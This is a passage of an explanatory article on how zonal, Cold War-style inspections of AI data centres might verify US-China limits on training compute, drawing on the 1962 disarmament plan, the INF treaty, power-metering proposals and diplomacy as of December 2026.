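A government might also object to declaring its totals. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A Chinese declaration would show whether he was right, and perhaps how many smuggled chips the country had. Khrushchev had a similar reason not to declare how few missiles he had. The sealed declarations designed with North Korea in mind could delay disclosure of each zone's contents until that zone opened.

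### The secrets inside

Owners most want to protect the model weights, training methods and customers' data inside the building. Baker and colleagues therefore survey only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential, and they name theft as the main danger.

A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model the next day, whereas learning where a missile is helps only if there is a war.

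The 1962 plan let inspectors into only a few zones at a time because the danger was that they would enter too many places. In a data centre, the danger depends more on how closely they look, because counting chips reveals much less than re-running jobs. A zonal scheme for data centres should therefore mainly limit the depth of inspection.

A modern version could therefore open every declared site at once and deepen the inspections each year. In the first year inspectors would count chips and read power meters. They could check the cables between machines in the second year, check the register of jobs in the third, and re-run some of the jobs in the fourth. Each state would still reveal more as the limits tightened, which was the bargain the Americans offered in 1962. The drawback is that inspectors would learn little in the early years about what the chips were doing.

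### Coverage when nothing is destroyed

Godber could offer to open 10 per cent of the zones for 10 per cent of disarmament because the weapons were going to be eliminated. In the invented agreement, the state keeps the same 900,000 chips from the first year to the fourth. Only the limit falls, and it is hard to convert that into a number of zones. The limit drops by 90 per cent between the first year and the second, so Godber's rule would require 90 per cent of the zones to be open. The schedule above opens a quarter of the zones for each new limit, which is simple but not based on the danger.

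The American outline also tied inspection to "the degree of risk", which is a better guide here. That risk depends on what the closed sites could do in the year before the next zones open. The table assumes that all of a site's chips run at full speed.

| Limit (FLOP) | Time for one large site to reach it | Time for one small site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 86 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^26 | 9 days | 116 days |
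| 10^25 | 21 hours | 12 days |
| 10^24 | 2 hours | 28 hours |

In the first year only the four large sites could exceed the limit, so inspectors would need access only to those. In the second year any of the 36 small sites could exceed it in under four months, so inspectors would need access to all 40, and the gradual opening would be over. The random draw matches this risk badly, because on average it would leave three of the four large sites closed in the first year.

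Even this assumes each site works alone. If the 36 small sites could train one model together without losing speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 32 days.

Late inspection is also a bigger problem for AI than for missiles. Inspectors who open a zone and find a hidden missile can watch the state destroy it, but if they find evidence of a forbidden training run, the model already exists and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, includes among its tests for an AI agreement whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

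### Work that leaves by cable

The 1962 plan sealed a zone once it was selected so that nobody could move weapons out. Sealing chips inside a data centre would be fairly easy, because a large site in the example has nearly 17,000 servers of eight chips each, and its owner could not truck them away unnoticed in an afternoon. Under the INF treaty, once inspectors had named a base, nothing covered by the treaty could leave it, and this rule would suit a data centre well.

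But the owner can move the work without moving the chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second could copy it to a data centre in another zone in under three minutes. Moving a run in progress would mean copying more than the weights, but it would still take minutes. When the inspectors arrived, they would find the right number of chips, in use for answering customers' questions.

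A training run may be spread across several zones from the start. *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter's survey of the largest sites, describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry.

Inspectors could disconnect the site while they searched it, but that would also cut off its customers. A permanent cap on the traffic between sites would be less disruptive. Slow links like those Scher and Thiergart describe between groups of chips would, if used between zones, make it very inefficient to train one model across several sites. But a cap would not stop a job from moving. At one gigabit a second, the two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to copy, less than the nine hours the Soviet Union had to bring INF inspectors to the base they had named.

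Sealing each site's records would work better than sealing off traffic between zones. Every site in the country, including those in closed zones, would log its power use and network traffic in a form it could not alter later. If the owner moved a job from zone 7 to zone 12, the logs would show power use falling in zone 7 and rising in zone 12. Inspectors would read the zone 12 log when that zone opened, and the owner could not know when that would be.

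Baker and colleagues would also compare the power readings with the owner's declared jobs, a method they call compute accounting. They think engineers could fit the sensors to existing data centres, but somebody must still design or identify suitable sensors. The checking would probably need a separate cluster of computers that both sides trusted.

Once every site has tamper-proof logs, the two states have little reason to leave them unread for three years. From the beginning, they could exchange power readings from all 40 sites and use the zones only to decide which buildings inspectors enter.

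### Sites that nobody declared

Zonal inspection has one clear advantage over the proposals to sample chips from a list, because inspectors searching a whole zone might come across a secret data centre by accident. An inspector who draws from a list of declared sites can find unauthorised training but not unauthorised data centres, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats as a separate kind of violation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a monitoring system for rival states, leaves secret data centres out of its scope but accepts that they are a very important problem that has to be solved first.

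While searching an Ohio business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were not yet in their database (Epoch AI). Epoch estimates that the database covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 78 per cent, so much of it remains to be found.

Suppose the invented state also has a secret site with 10,000 chips. If inspectors draw five zones at random each year and always recognise a data centre when they search its zone, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it in the first year and a 50 per cent chance by the end of the second.

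The example optimistically assumes that they always recognise it. If the state covers two million square kilometres, roughly the size of Mexico, each zone is about as big as South Korea. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious explosion, a hundredth of the area of one zone.

Electricity records could help inspectors find the secret site, though they would not have helped them find missiles. The site would need about 10 megawatts around the clock. In an open zone, the electricity company could give inspectors a list of every customer above one megawatt, and inspectors could visit those that didn't match a declared data centre or a known factory. A site with its own gas turbines would not be on the list, but it would need a fuel supply. Searching by power use becomes less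 useful as the limit falls, because the few dozen chips that could break the lowest limit would use no more power than a large shop.

Neither state's zones would include data centres in other countries. The Soviet Union complained of the same gap over American air bases in Turkey. A state that had opened all its own zones could still rent chips in a third country, and inspectors would have no right to follow the work there unless that country joined the agreement. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

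### A first step or full monitoring

The best argument for zones is that governments could start using them before the technology for anything better is ready. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of auditing he discusses is not yet feasible. It would add destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. In the invented agreement, inspectors would visit only ten sites in the first year, which a new inspectorate could manage while still training its staff.

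*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial, incomplete system, with legal powers and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. It predicts that without such preparations, verification will be harder for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. This supports the zonal approach, since opening five zones would set a precedent for letting foreign inspectors into data centres, and a crisis might later persuade both governments to open the rest.

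The argument for declaring everything at the start is that gradual opening would achieve very little for data centres. It was meant to protect secret locations, and the locations of large data centres aren't secret. It also relies on declarations staying roughly accurate for a year, but data centres are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch's ranking of 6 November listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, about a quarter less than the figure on Epoch's data page later that month.

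Full monitoring of a few places also has a precedent. Besides its yearly quota of visits, the INF treaty let each side keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Thirty Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Thirty inspectors at each of the four large sites would require only 120 people. Their job would be harder because, unlike a missile, a trained model can leave a site without passing through the gate.

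*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford study, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics but still concludes that states could, with serious effort, verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years. Its scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres. Until that hardware exists, inspectors would have to rely on the physical access that Scher and colleagues propose.

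The two approaches can be combined. Inspectors would watch the four large sites continuously from the first day, since only those could break the first limit on their own. The states would also declare the 36 small sites on the first day and open them all by the second year. Inspectors would use randomly drawn zones only to look for undeclared sites. This would remove most of what made the 1962 plan a compromise, because neither side would be keeping a declared site closed.

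### Diplomacy in December 2026

No zonal inspection scheme for AI data centres is under negotiation. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The dialogue was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These aims do not include inspection or limits on compute.

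The channel for reporting incidents was not yet working in mid-November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed it in September, but the two governments were still relying mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted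 that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Data-centre inspections would be of little use for this promise, since counting chips can't show whether a human was involved in a military decision.

On the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). An international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with that position. Chinese officials speak more favourably of international cooperation, but the public accounts of the talks do not mention a Chinese offer to admit inspectors. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

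Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published a joint paper by American, Chinese and European authors. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn AI policy goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They sort the ways of checking these claims into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say some are more mature than others. They also say finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.
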